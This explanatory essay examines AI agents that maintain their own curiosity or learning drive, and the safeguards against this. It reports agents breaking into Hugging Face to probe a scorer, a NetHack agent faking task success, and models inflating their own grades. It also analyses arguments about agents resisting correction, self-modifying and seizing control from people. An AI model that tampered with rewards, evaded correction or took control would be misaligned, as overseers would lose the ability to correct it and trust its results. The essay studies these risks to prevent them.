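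Neither study involved a reward for learning, and neither did the largest recent case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automated scorer worked.

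The agents went to great lengths to get information, even running experiments, because they wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. They had already worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success, but kept investigating because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. This can look like curiosity, but they were pursuing a score that someone else had set rather than restoring a drive to learn.

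## What does a self-maintained drive do to the agent's other goals and to human control?

A learning drive can interfere with an agent's work even if the agent never tampers with its reward. As the earlier example of the rewarding corner showed, a drive that never fades can give the agent more reward than finishing the task would. An agent with such a drive also stands to lose reward if people switch it off, change its goals or leave it with nothing new to do.

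### When exploring pays more than finishing

Suppose an agent earns an intrinsic reward of 0.02 per step for as long as it explores. It can also finish its task on the fiftieth step, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, exploring forever is worth

0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

Finishing is worth the curiosity reward from those 50 steps plus the discounted task reward:

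0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.79 + 0.61 = 1.40

An agent that maximises total reward never finishes the task, even though the reward for finishing is fifty times the bonus for one step of exploring. If the bonus stops after 50 steps, exploring is worth only 0.79, which is less than finishing is worth, so the agent finishes the task.

The length of the route does not affect this choice. Whenever the agent finishes, it gives up all later curiosity reward, worth 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98 at that point, for a single reward of 1. The two are equal when the bonus is about 0.0101 per step, so a permanent bonus of just over 1% of the task reward is enough to make not finishing the better option. With a discount factor of 0.999, about 0.1% is enough, so an agent that looks further ahead is easier to distract.

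A long but temporary bonus causes delay instead. If the bonus lasts for 500 steps and the agent can finish at any time, its best plan is to explore until step 500 and then finish. The task takes ten times as long as it should, but the agent still completes it. If the agent can keep renewing the bonus before it expires, the agent never finishes the task.

This result depends largely on success ending the episode. If the agent could go on exploring afterwards, it would keep the 2.0 and gain 0.61 by finishing. Designers can often let an agent continue after success, but not after shutdown. Once its task is done, an agent with the permanent bonus loses 2.0 if someone switches it off, however long it has been running, whereas an agent whose bonus has faded loses no reward.

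These figures describe the best possible plan. Real learners can also neglect a task that the best plan would complete, as Metoyer's agents did.

### Two harmless rewards that combine badly

Curiosity can also change how an agent pursues its task. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, found an example in NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. They used the language model Llama 2 to compare pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens", and trained a reward function on its preferences. They then reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game. The resulting reward is partly a count bonus that resets with every game, although most of its information comes from the language model rather than the agent's own knowledge.

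In general, an agent trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still.

The exception was a task in which the agent earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, yet it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near other monsters without attacking them until one of them looked like the oracle. The software checked only what nearby characters looked like, so it recorded a success. This is input tampering, because the agent changed the input to the task reward without finding the real oracle.

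The agent with only the task reward never discovered this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition". They explain that the intrinsic reward gave the agent abilities it could use to exploit the task reward. The trick requires an agent to survive for thousands of turns, and the intrinsic reward had encouraged survival.

When the team reworded the language model's prompt with little change in meaning, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle, so this kind of failure is hard to predict from the rewards alone. The fault in the task reward was easier to deal with. When success during hallucinations didn't count, the agent still did well, though it succeeded less often.

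### Would the agent rewrite its own goals?

An agent that could edit its own program might resolve a conflict between curiosity and its task by changing one of those goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent would choose to do this. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A utility function represents the agent's goal by scoring each history of actions and observations.

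The answer depends on how the agent scores the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goal it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present goal, but an ignorant agent assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, while a realistic agent correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act.

Suppose a robot scores 1 for each step in which it learns something, and it expects to learn something in five of the next ten steps. It could rewrite the rule so that every step scores 1. After that, it would have no reason to look for anything new, and would learn something in only one of the ten steps, by luck. Without discounting, the three agents compare the plans like this:

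| Agent | Keep the rule | Rewrite the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to switch to a goal that gives every situation the top score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent changes itself only in ways that keep every later version acting optimally by the original goal. Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, and the newer theorem covers every optimal policy.

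The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best plan and knows which of its actions would modify the agent itself. It also covers only changes to the goal, so a realistic agent may still tamper with its inputs.

Realistic agents avoid damaging themselves, but they also resist correction, as the agent in the diamond grid did when it avoided its user. The version of that agent that accepted correction is essentially an ignorant agent. It does not account for how changes to itself will affect its later behavior, so people can correct it, but it may also damage itself.

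How an agent treats its own learning drive depends on why it values learning. If learning is part of its goal, as it is for Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, a realistic agent won't replace its drive with a constant reward, because its later self would learn less. It would also resist a designer who tried to lower β, just as the knowledge-seeker would resist changes to its code. But if its goal assigns less and less value to repeated visits, the fading of its drive is part of what the agent wants, so it has no reason to undo it.

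Now suppose that the agent cares only about its task, and that it explores because its designers made it act at random in 5% of steps. If its best action gives a reward of 1 and a random action gives nothing, exploring lowers the expected reward by 0.05 per step, or by 5 out of a discounted total of 100. A realistic agent that is sure it already knows the best action will remove the exploration. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn of this outcome. The agent would keep any exploration that it expected to increase its total reward, but its expectations could be wrong, and it would be less likely to find out once it had stopped exploring.

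They describe a similar problem with agents whose goals are supposed to change as they learn what people want. A realistic agent would want to keep the goals it started with, so it would change itself so that it stopped learning new ones. It could remain curious about everything else. An agent with a strong drive to learn about the world may therefore still stop learning from the people in charge of it.

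### Goals that change without a decision

An agent's goals can also change as a side effect of learning. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways this happens. Motivation drift is a change in what the agent wants, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. Representation drift is a change in how the agent understands what it wants. For example, someone who decides that cows are pets may start to protect cows, although their concern for pets has not changed.

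People's motivations drift because things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people come to want money. Learning could become rewarding to an artificial agent in the same way. If a robot keeps finding coins by exploring, it can come to value exploring for its own sake, and it may continue after the coins have run out. This might not last, since the animal research mentioned earlier suggests that such associations fade unless the original reward renews them.

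Representation drift is a particular problem for an agent that never stops learning. Herd and colleagues discuss an agent that is supposed to make diamonds, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. Once it learns about quarks and describes matter in other terms, it may misinterpret that definition. A learning drive can drift too. A visit counter depends on what the agent treats as the same place. If the agent starts to distinguish rooms by the position of every speck of dust, each room becomes new again and the count bonus recovers, even though nobody has changed the formula or wiped the counter.

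Fixing an agent's goals in advance, and never letting other things acquire value by association, could prevent motivation drift. But Herd and colleagues argue that it makes representation drift, a change in how the agent understands its goals, more dangerous. People who lose their religious faith often go on helping the poor because they have come to value helping for its own sake. An agent with a few fixed goals has no such acquired values to keep its behavior steady when its understanding of those goals changes. However, an agent whose values can spread by association is more likely to tamper with its own motives or to accept a simulation in place of the real thing.

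The chapter also gives a reason to doubt that judging plans by its present goals would make an agent reject tampering. People value very general ideas, such as trying something new and enjoyable, so someone who has never used a pleasure machine can want one by their present standards. An agent with a strong drive for novelty might accept a new source of reward for the same reason. This weakens the case for applying the theorem to curious agents, which may treat modifying themselves as an experience to learn from. But the chapter relies on comparisons with people and reports no experiments.

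### Learning without taking correction

An agent might also keep its drive up by modifying its own learning system. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that change their own models or update rules whenever a change increases their utility on the evidence they have. Such a change can also undermine the conditions that make learning possible, a conflict Wang, Dorchen and Jin call the utility–learning tension.

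In one example, an agent sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. Given 20 points at different positions, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Each increase in degree can improve the fit, but even a perfect fit is no evidence that the polynomial will classify the next point correctly.

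The paper's main theorem is about capacity, which for these models is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. A polynomial of degree d has a capacity of d + 1. The agent can be guaranteed that, with enough data, its predictions will be close to the best its models allow, whatever process produces the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models it could reach by modifying itself. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap.

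A badly designed learning drive could make the tension worse, although the paper does not study curiosity. An agent rewarded for learning progress, measured by its error on its training examples, could earn a bonus each time a higher degree reduced that error, even if its predictions for new points did not improve. The theorem is a less reliable guide to what such an agent would need, because it assumes that every example comes independently from the same unchanging source, whereas curious agents choose their own examples, often in a changing world.

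Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent can keep passing behavioural tests while becoming harder for humans to correct. Their simplest example is a learner that responds to both task reward and human correction, and gradually changes its update rule to give correction less weight. It continues to learn and gets better at its task, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. They call this structural incorrigibility, because it can arise without the agent aiming to resist correction. The agent only has to find that certain corrections reduce its reward and modify itself to weaken their effect.

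Their evidence for this is slight. They trained a small classifier on artificial data, stopping one copy at a fixed limit while another kept training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss nearly doubled with the longer training. After both copies received the same corrective training, the first improved by 0.0050 on separate test data and the second by 0.0044. The reported spreads, 0.0039 and 0.0033, were several times the difference between those improvements. Neither copy had modified itself. They present the study as an illustration, and it mainly shows that a model can become somewhat harder to correct if it trains for too long.

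A network that has lost plasticity can't learn from corrections, so maintaining plasticity helps keep an agent correctable. But a highly plastic agent may still learn only what its drive rewards. Wang and colleagues regard methods for maintaining plasticity, such as resetting unused units, as ordinary continual learning as long as the designers control them. They see a new safety problem when the agent can alter those methods, bypass them or choose when to use them.

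### Curiosity as a reason to seek control

Besides defending its goals against changes, a curious agent might try to gain control over its surroundings. Steve Byrnes makes this argument in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, about LeCun's design for an autonomous agent whose fixed intrinsic cost would include curiosity. If such an agent realised that people might not give it enough new and interesting things to do, it would have a reason to gain power over its situation, so it could satisfy its curiosity without asking permission.

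Byrnes considers two replies. The first is that designers could leave curiosity out. He thinks an AI may not work without it, and that many other goals, such as designing a better solar cell, would create the same incentive. The second is that people could treat the AI well, since curious humans often make good colleagues. He answers that humans also have motives such as kindness and respect for norms, and that an agent without them might cooperate only while cooperation served its other goals.

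His answer to the first reply also weakens the case against curiosity in particular. If almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek control, a curious agent may be no worse than the rest. But a permanent drive to learn gives an agent a reason that doesn't run out, whereas an agent that wants a better solar cell has less to gain from control once it has the design.

The argument also requires the agent to plan far ahead, to see people as an obstacle and to be able to get around them. Taking control could even make the agent's surroundings less interesting to it, since people are among the least predictable things in them. This gives a curious agent a reason to keep people around, though not to obey them.

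Reward tampering could give an agent a stronger motive to take control from people. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from its rewards. Imagine that an engineer looks at a floor and types a score for a cleaning robot. The robot's reward may depend on the clean floor or on the number the engineer types, and during ordinary training both explanations make the same predictions. The robot can test them by typing a number itself. If the reward arrives, it learns that the number is enough. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers, so the agent has an incentive to take over the process that sends it.

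A count bonus has the same ambiguity. The designers mean it to represent new experience, but the agent may learn that it gets the bonus whenever the counter is low.

Once an agent is tampering, it gains by preventing people from stopping it. Suppose tampering brings a reward of 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone will end the tampering for good. The tampering is then worth

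1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

Without that risk, it would be worth 100. If the agent reduces the risk to 0.1% per step, the value rises to about 91, and at 0.01% it is about 99. Each further precaution adds less, so how many the agent would take depends on how much value it gives up to take them. The agent also has more to protect with a count bonus than with Metoyer's homeostatic reward, because it can restore the count bonus repeatedly, while the homeostatic reward has a ceiling.

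Some researchers expect such an agent to take extreme measures to secure its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes an agent that takes over the world and neutralises everyone who could interfere, after which it can give itself the maximum reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that the agent would compete with people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

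These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The agent must care about future reward, and consider and test rival explanations of that reward. It must also find a way to tamper, expect the benefits of more protection to outweigh the drawbacks, and be able to defeat the people who try to stop it. A very capable agent might foresee that tampering would work even if it had never tried it. But the argument does not show that ordinary training would produce an agent that cares about reward.

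### Do trained agents aim at reward at all?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, challenged that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In common training methods, the algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. The agent need not have any concept of the reward, let alone pursue it. A robot that earns reward for clearing cups from tables may learn to aim for clear tables, or may just develop a habit of picking up cups. If the robot has never tampered with its reward during training, the algorithm has never strengthened tampering.

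Byrnes makes a similar argument about agents that plan explicitly, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He describes an agent that chooses plans according to its learned desires, while a separate process adjusts those desires when a reward differs from what the agent predicted. In simplified form, the adjustment is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

where α is the rate of learning. Suppose the agent already expects eating candy to bring a reward of 1, and it does. The difference is zero and nothing changes. If the agent later discovers that a signal in its own circuits also predicts this reward, it has learned a fact, but it has no new desire for the signal. Timing may also work against a desire for reward, because the process may give most of the credit to things that come shortly before the reward.

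Byrnes does not rule out such a desire. He distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks the weak kind is more likely. People generally want to feel good, but nearly all also care about other things.

A learning drive may have less of this protection. Candy brings the same reward each time, so the adjustments stop, but a count bonus changes with every visit. A bonus of 1/√N is 1, 0.71 and 0.58 over the first three visits to a room, so an agent that expects the last value again is wrong each time and the adjustments continue. An agent that has noticed its visit counter could predict every bonus exactly from the count, so low counts might gradually acquire a value of their own. This probably depends on which idea the agent forms first, because "somewhere I haven't been" predicts the bonus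 just as well until someone interferes with the counter.

The available experiments support part of Turner's argument. Metoyer's agents earned far less reward than was available, which is evidence against the idea that they were maximising it. But Africa and Ting's language models learned to inflate their own grades when the grades determined their reward. Training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and in that experiment inflated grades occurred from the start. Turner's argument is therefore little reassurance if, during training, the agent might find a way to restore its drive by chance.

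The objection is harder to sustain for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a scorer worked. Their behavior shows that trained systems can pursue a measure of their success and plan how to influence it. A test score isn't the same as the reward used in training, so the agents' interest in the score doesn't prove that they wanted reward.

Cohen and colleagues' argument and Turner's can both be right, because they concern different designs. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that treats reward as evidence of its goal and plans to get more reward. Turner considers an agent that reward has shaped, but which may pursue something other than reward. We need evidence about a particular system to tell which description fits it better.

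Even if an agent doesn't aim at reward, it may resist human control. Byrnes points out that an agent that understands how training edits its desires would by default have a reason to sabotage the process. By comparison, he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. An agent could in principle come to approve of having its desires edited, but he suspects that designers would need tools for inspecting its thoughts to achieve this.

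An agent might keep up its intrinsic reward without caring about reward. Suppose its training has left it with a desire to study insects. As the intrinsic reward for studying insects fades, further training will weaken that desire. If the agent wants to keep the desire, it could restore the reward or try to stop the training. A researcher who measured only the intrinsic reward could not distinguish this agent from one that wanted the reward itself.

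## How can a learning drive be kept up safely?

Metoyer's agents still failed their task when their reward was capped, and penalizing tampering worked only because he knew which action to penalize. Designers who cannot foresee every way an agent might raise its own learning drive need a more general method. The most direct idea is to put the rule for the drive where the agent cannot change it.

### A rule that nobody can change

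Yann LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous agent puts curiosity in a part that learning cannot change. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the agent has a cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or wasted energy. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, and the agent plans to keep that cost low in the long run. Curiosity is part of the intrinsic cost, which falls when the agent meets a new situation. In passages that Byrnes quotes, LeCun insists that neither learning nor anyone outside may modify the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

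This rules out the deepest of the five forms of control, so the agent cannot replace its novelty bonus with a constant. It can still come to value new things by association, because its critic learns, but the critic has to keep matching a cost function that does not change.

This design still leaves two ways for learning to change the agent's drive. First, a module called the configurator prepares the others for each task and may adjust the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times. If the configurator learns and can increase curiosity, the agent controls the weight of its drive even though the rule is fixed. Meta AI lists how to build and train the configurator among its open questions. Second, the intrinsic cost depends on the state of the world as the perception module represents it or the world model predicts it, and both of those modules learn. A change in either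 can make a fixed novelty bonus rise again, as in the earlier example of the dusty rooms.

Byrnes argues that an agent could also look for inputs that fool the fixed module. In his example, engineers ask people to rate video frames, for instance by whether anyone nearby is happy, then train a network on the ratings and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. The agent notices that films of happy people also please it, so it starts making its own. While adjusting its editing software, it discovers that certain textures make a film enormously pleasing to watch on a loop, because they act as adversarial examples (inputs that fool a neural network) for the frozen network.

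The critic has a similar weakness. An agent that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its experience, and the critic will misjudge some of them. The agent picks the plans that look best, so it will tend to pick ones the critic has rated too favorably.

These are thought experiments about a design that LeCun only sketched, and Byrnes fills in many of the details himself. Freezing the network does not prevent the first failure, and may even help the agent, since a trick that works once will keep working. Byrnes's example is about kindness, but a frozen network that detects novelty would have the same flaw.

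Designers can't freeze curiosity completely, because they can freeze the formula but not the count it uses. In the earlier example, the agent still gained by wiping its visit counter even though the formula was fixed. Even with an accurate counter, the fixed bonus in Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine rewarded the lit display more than the answer about the alarm.

Fixing the rule in place still narrows the problem, because a counter is easier to guard than a whole program. But if the rule turns out to be wrong, a ban on outside modification stops the designers from correcting it. If they keep access for themselves, the agent could gain that access too.

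### Making the drive harmless to the best policy

A different approach accepts that the agent will influence its bonus and arranges for the influence to cancel out. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward

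F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot stands three steps from its goal, the potential is minus the number of steps remaining, and γ = 0.9. Walking straight there gives extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which add up to exactly 3 after discounting. If the robot first bumps into a wall and stays where it is, it gets 0.3 for the wasted step and then the same three rewards one step later, so the discounted total is still 3.

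Written out over an episode of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + … + (γᵀΦ_T − γᵀ⁻¹Φ_(T−1)) = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

If the potential is zero wherever the episode can end, only −Φ₀ remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect it. Adding F therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this theorem and its converse, which is that no other form of reward that depends only on single moves between states can guarantee this result without further assumptions about the environment or the task reward.

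The potential can also change during training, as Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential while the agent learns. A learning drive would also need a changeable potential, since the potential would shift whenever the agent learned something. But the terms cancel only if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent visited it. Bahrpeyma warns that common training software, which stores old experiences and reuses them later, can separate a state from that potential.

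Most curiosity bonuses are not potential-based. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that this is true of two widely used ones, E3B and NovelD, which may therefore change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to convert such bonuses into a potential-based form. The agent collects its bonuses as usual during an episode. At the last step, the method subtracts all the bonuses the agent has accumulated, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains. The method requires that the bonus at each step not depend on future actions.

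The conversion removes the reason to wipe the counter. Over ten steps, honest visits earned 0.98 and wiping earned 4.70, but both come to zero after the final subtraction. Forbes and colleagues report that their method kept agents from settling on a worse policy in DoorKey and in Cliff Walking, another small grid task, and that it could speed up training.

The subtraction can be awkward in long episodes because later rewards are discounted more, so a later subtraction must be larger to cancel the same bonus. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 requires subtracting about 2.7 if the subtraction comes 100 steps later, and more than 600 if it comes at the end of a 640-step episode. A subtraction that large could easily obscure a task reward of about 1. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) develops a more general family of conversions, called GRM, that works for any reward function.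 *Satisfied, Not Solving* cites a 2025 study by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues in which a correction of this kind reduced some reward hacking in MiniGrid.

The guarantee has limits for an agent that maintains its own drive to learn. It preserves the best policy for the task reward as the agent receives it, so if that policy involves faking the task reward, shaping won't stop the faking. It also assumes that the weight on the curiosity bonus is fixed. An agent that could raise the weight tenfold while collecting bonuses, then lower it again before the matching deductions, would keep nine-tenths of what it had collected. The guarantee also does not apply when a learned reward replaces the task reward, as when language models train on their own grades.

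A bonus that cancels out also cannot give an agent a lasting reason to learn. It can guide an agent that is still working out how to do its task, but once the agent has found the best policy, the bonus gives it no reason to look at anything else.

### How the homeostatic reward differs

Homeostatic reward looks almost the same as potential-based shaping. If D is the agent's total drive, the homeostatic reward at each step is D(before) − D(after). Shaping with −D as the potential gives D(before) − γD(after). It differs from homeostatic reward only in the factor γ and in setting D to zero when the episode ends.

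That is enough to determine whether an agent benefits from tampering. Suppose the drive starts at 0.75, γ is 0.99 and, for simplicity, the needs do not grow. The agent either ignores its needs for the whole episode or resets them to zero on the first step.

| Discounted intrinsic return | Ignores its needs | Resets at once |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Potential-based version | 0.75 | 0.75 |

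In the potential-based version, an agent that ignores its needs receives 0.0075 at each step and 0.75 at the end, which adds up to 0.75 after discounting. It therefore has no reason to press the reset, but also no reason to satisfy its needs honestly. The homeostatic version lacks the compensating terms, so unmet needs reduce the agent's reward, and this makes the drive last.

### What is a guarantee about the optimum worth?

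Bahrpeyma separates two questions about reward shaping. The first is whether the best policy for the modified reward is still best for the task, and the second is whether the modified problem is easier to learn. Theoretical results mostly address the first question. The claim in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that an agent cannot "hack" a converted reward likewise applies only to an agent that has converged to an optimal policy. Metoyer's agents never converged to one, although solving the task would have given them more reward.

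*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested the exact potential-based form on agents that see only a small patch of a 9-by-9 grid. In one task, the agent must find the only gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. The paper compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest safe path, with a cruder bonus that rewards getting closer but doesn't penalize moving away. Each row covers ten runs with a 7-by-7 view.

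| Added reward | Success rate averaged over training | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 28.9% |
| Crude progress bonus | 0.00 | 7.7% |

Cancellation is useful because without it, as with the crude bonus, an agent can collect up to about 2.0 after discounting by stepping back and forth between two squares. This is roughly as much as the discounted return for reaching the goal. All 20 runs with the crude bonus failed, including ten on a second task with a wall in place of the lava.

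The deaths happen because the guarantee requires both potentials to be zero wherever the episode ends, including in the lava. Away from the goal they are negative, so a step into lava gives extra reward. Halfway to the goal under the straight-line potential, that step gives about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. The extra reward over the whole episode is the same either way, so dying is never the best plan, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the larger immediate reward.

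On the task with the wall, all ten agents without any added reward learned, but three of ten with the shortest-path potential and a 5-by-5 view went round in loops and never did. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small positive reward this potential gives for standing still. When they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, two of ten agents still never learned, and the researchers did not identify the cause.

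These potentials measured distance rather than curiosity, and the study covers only two small tasks and one algorithm. Still, it shows that rewards with practically the same best policy can lead to very different training. The guarantee removes one reason for an agent to neglect its task, but designers still have to monitor what the agent does during training.

### Making curiosity give way to the task

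Potential-based shaping makes curiosity neutral in the long run. Designers can instead let it count, but only as long as the task does not suffer. In 2022, Eric Chen and colleagues proposed a constraint of this kind. With J for expected return, the agent should

maximise J_ext + J_int, provided that J_ext is no lower than a policy trained on the task alone would earn

An algorithm can enforce this by maximising (1 + α)·J_ext + J_int, where α is an extra weight on the task. It raises α while the curious policy earns less task reward than the reference policy, and lowers α when the shortfall disappears.

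In the first example of a permanent bonus, staying in a rewarding corner was worth 10 and finishing the task was worth 5. The agent leaves the corner once α exceeds 1. If the agent multiplied its bonus by ten, the corner would be worth 100 and α would have to exceed 19. The constraint can therefore outweigh an inflated drive as long as the inflation has a limit and the agent cannot change α.

The constraint gives no protection until the agent has earned some task reward, because the curious policy and the reference policy both score zero. Until then, a policy that watches a noisy television satisfies the constraint as well as one that searches the maze. Agent57's meta-controller had the same difficulty before it scored its first point in a hard game. The constraint also permits any tampering that doesn't reduce task reward, such as resetting a counter in spare time, and a policy that fakes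 its task reward fully satisfies the constraint.

A stricter scheme values curiosity only for the improvement that new information is likely to bring in the task. Suppose a delivery robot knows a route that takes 10 minutes. A new route takes 6 minutes with probability 0.3 and 20 minutes otherwise. Trying it once takes 5.8 extra minutes on average, but the possibility of finding a faster route saves an average of 1.2 minutes on each later delivery. With ten deliveries left, including the trial, trying the new route saves 5 minutes overall on average. With five left, it adds 1 minute, so the robot keeps to the old route.

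This kind of drive regulates itself. It disappears when nothing the robot could find out would change its choice, and returns if the robot learns that roadworks on the slow route may have finished. The robot gains nothing by forgetting what it knows, because forgetting only makes its next choice worse.

An agent can calculate the exact value of information only in tiny problems, because it has to consider every observation it might make and everything it might do in response. Novelty bonuses are easier to compute and can substitute for this value, but an agent can exploit the difference between the two. Valuing information by its use to the agent also ignores knowledge that would help someone else. A robot with five deliveries left won't test the new route, even if its replacement would use that route for years.

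An agent that seeks useful information can still behave badly. If it can influence its task score, information about how to do so is among the most useful it can find. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for that kind of information.

### Rewarding the state of the world

The safeguards so far leave the agent pursuing a signal. Hibbard wanted it to pursue facts about the world instead. He observes that when his dogs are out of sight, he judges how happy they are from his mental model of the house, not from what he can see, and that watching a film does not change his view of the real world. His agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from the model:

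u(h) = Σ P(z | h)·u(h, z), summed over the possible hidden histories z

Here h is the agent's record of actions and observations, and P(z | h) is the probability its model assigns to each account of what really happened. Suppose a cleaning robot has taped a picture of a clean floor over its camera, and its model assigns a 10% chance that the floor is clean. If a clean floor is worth 1, the robot's utility is 0.1, whatever the camera shows. A visit count could work the same way if the robot remembers wiping its counter.

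The designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has built its model, and hope that something in the model fits the description. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples but does not prove that it prevents self-delusion in general.

Learning poses a further difficulty because an agent can be wrong about what it knows. A robot that wrongly believes a gate is still locked will also believe that its map is accurate, so it cannot find what it has missed by checking its own model.

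Hibbard treats learning as a separate phase, in which a training utility motivates the agent until its predictions are good enough for the model-based utility to take over. The two can alternate afterwards, possibly depending on how accurate the agent judges its predictions to be. With that rule, the agent would keep up its own drive to learn, because curiosity would return when the world changed and its predictions began to fail. But if the training utility rewards surprise, the agent can stay near something random during training, so that its predictions remain poor and it never switches to the model-based utility.

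Everitt and Hutter's agent, which treats reward as evidence of what its designers value, may take only actions for which its two forecasts of reward agree. For every state s that the action could lead to and every reward r, the forecast B of what its sensors will report must match the forecast C from its beliefs about those values:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Suppose the chess program from the earlier example has no information about whether a position counts as a win, a draw or a loss, so C gives each a probability of 1/3. Rigging the sensor would raise B for a win to 1, which the rule forbids. If the program leaves the sensor alone, both forecasts are 1/3. It still learns, but on average its belief that the position is a win stays at 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. The rule therefore allows the agent to learn but not to push its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. That suits a learning drive, since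 nobody can know in advance which outcome the evidence from an untampered sensor will support.

With the restriction, the agent's plans depend only on which states it expects to reach and how much it thinks they are worth. Without it, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-maximiser. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and assumes that the forecasts agree whenever the sensors are intact and that at least one action is always allowed. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify the initial beliefs about values so that this holds. Real forecasts would rarely match exactly, so a working version would need some tolerance, which would allow small amounts of tampering. The rule also protects only the evidence, not the program that applies the rule.

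### Checks from outside

All these methods fail if the agent can alter whatever enforces them, so there has to be some part of the system it cannot change. The language-model experiments give the best evidence that this helps. Pu and colleagues' model kept improving when a filter it could not influence admitted only programs that ran reliably, and the model in *Propose, Solve, Verify* improved steadily with a formal verifier. For a learning drive, the protected check should measure what the agent can now predict or do, using questions it has not seen. An agent that knows the questions can produce near-copies of them, as CompassPlay's proposer did with its theorems.

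Checking every claim an agent makes about what it has learned takes a lot of work, and spot checks miss rare problems. If a fifth of an agent's claimed gains in knowledge are false, checking ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one false claim. If 5% are false, the chance falls to 40%, and it takes about 60 checks to reach 95%. Even a small share of false claims can matter, as the 5% leak in Pu and colleagues' filter showed.

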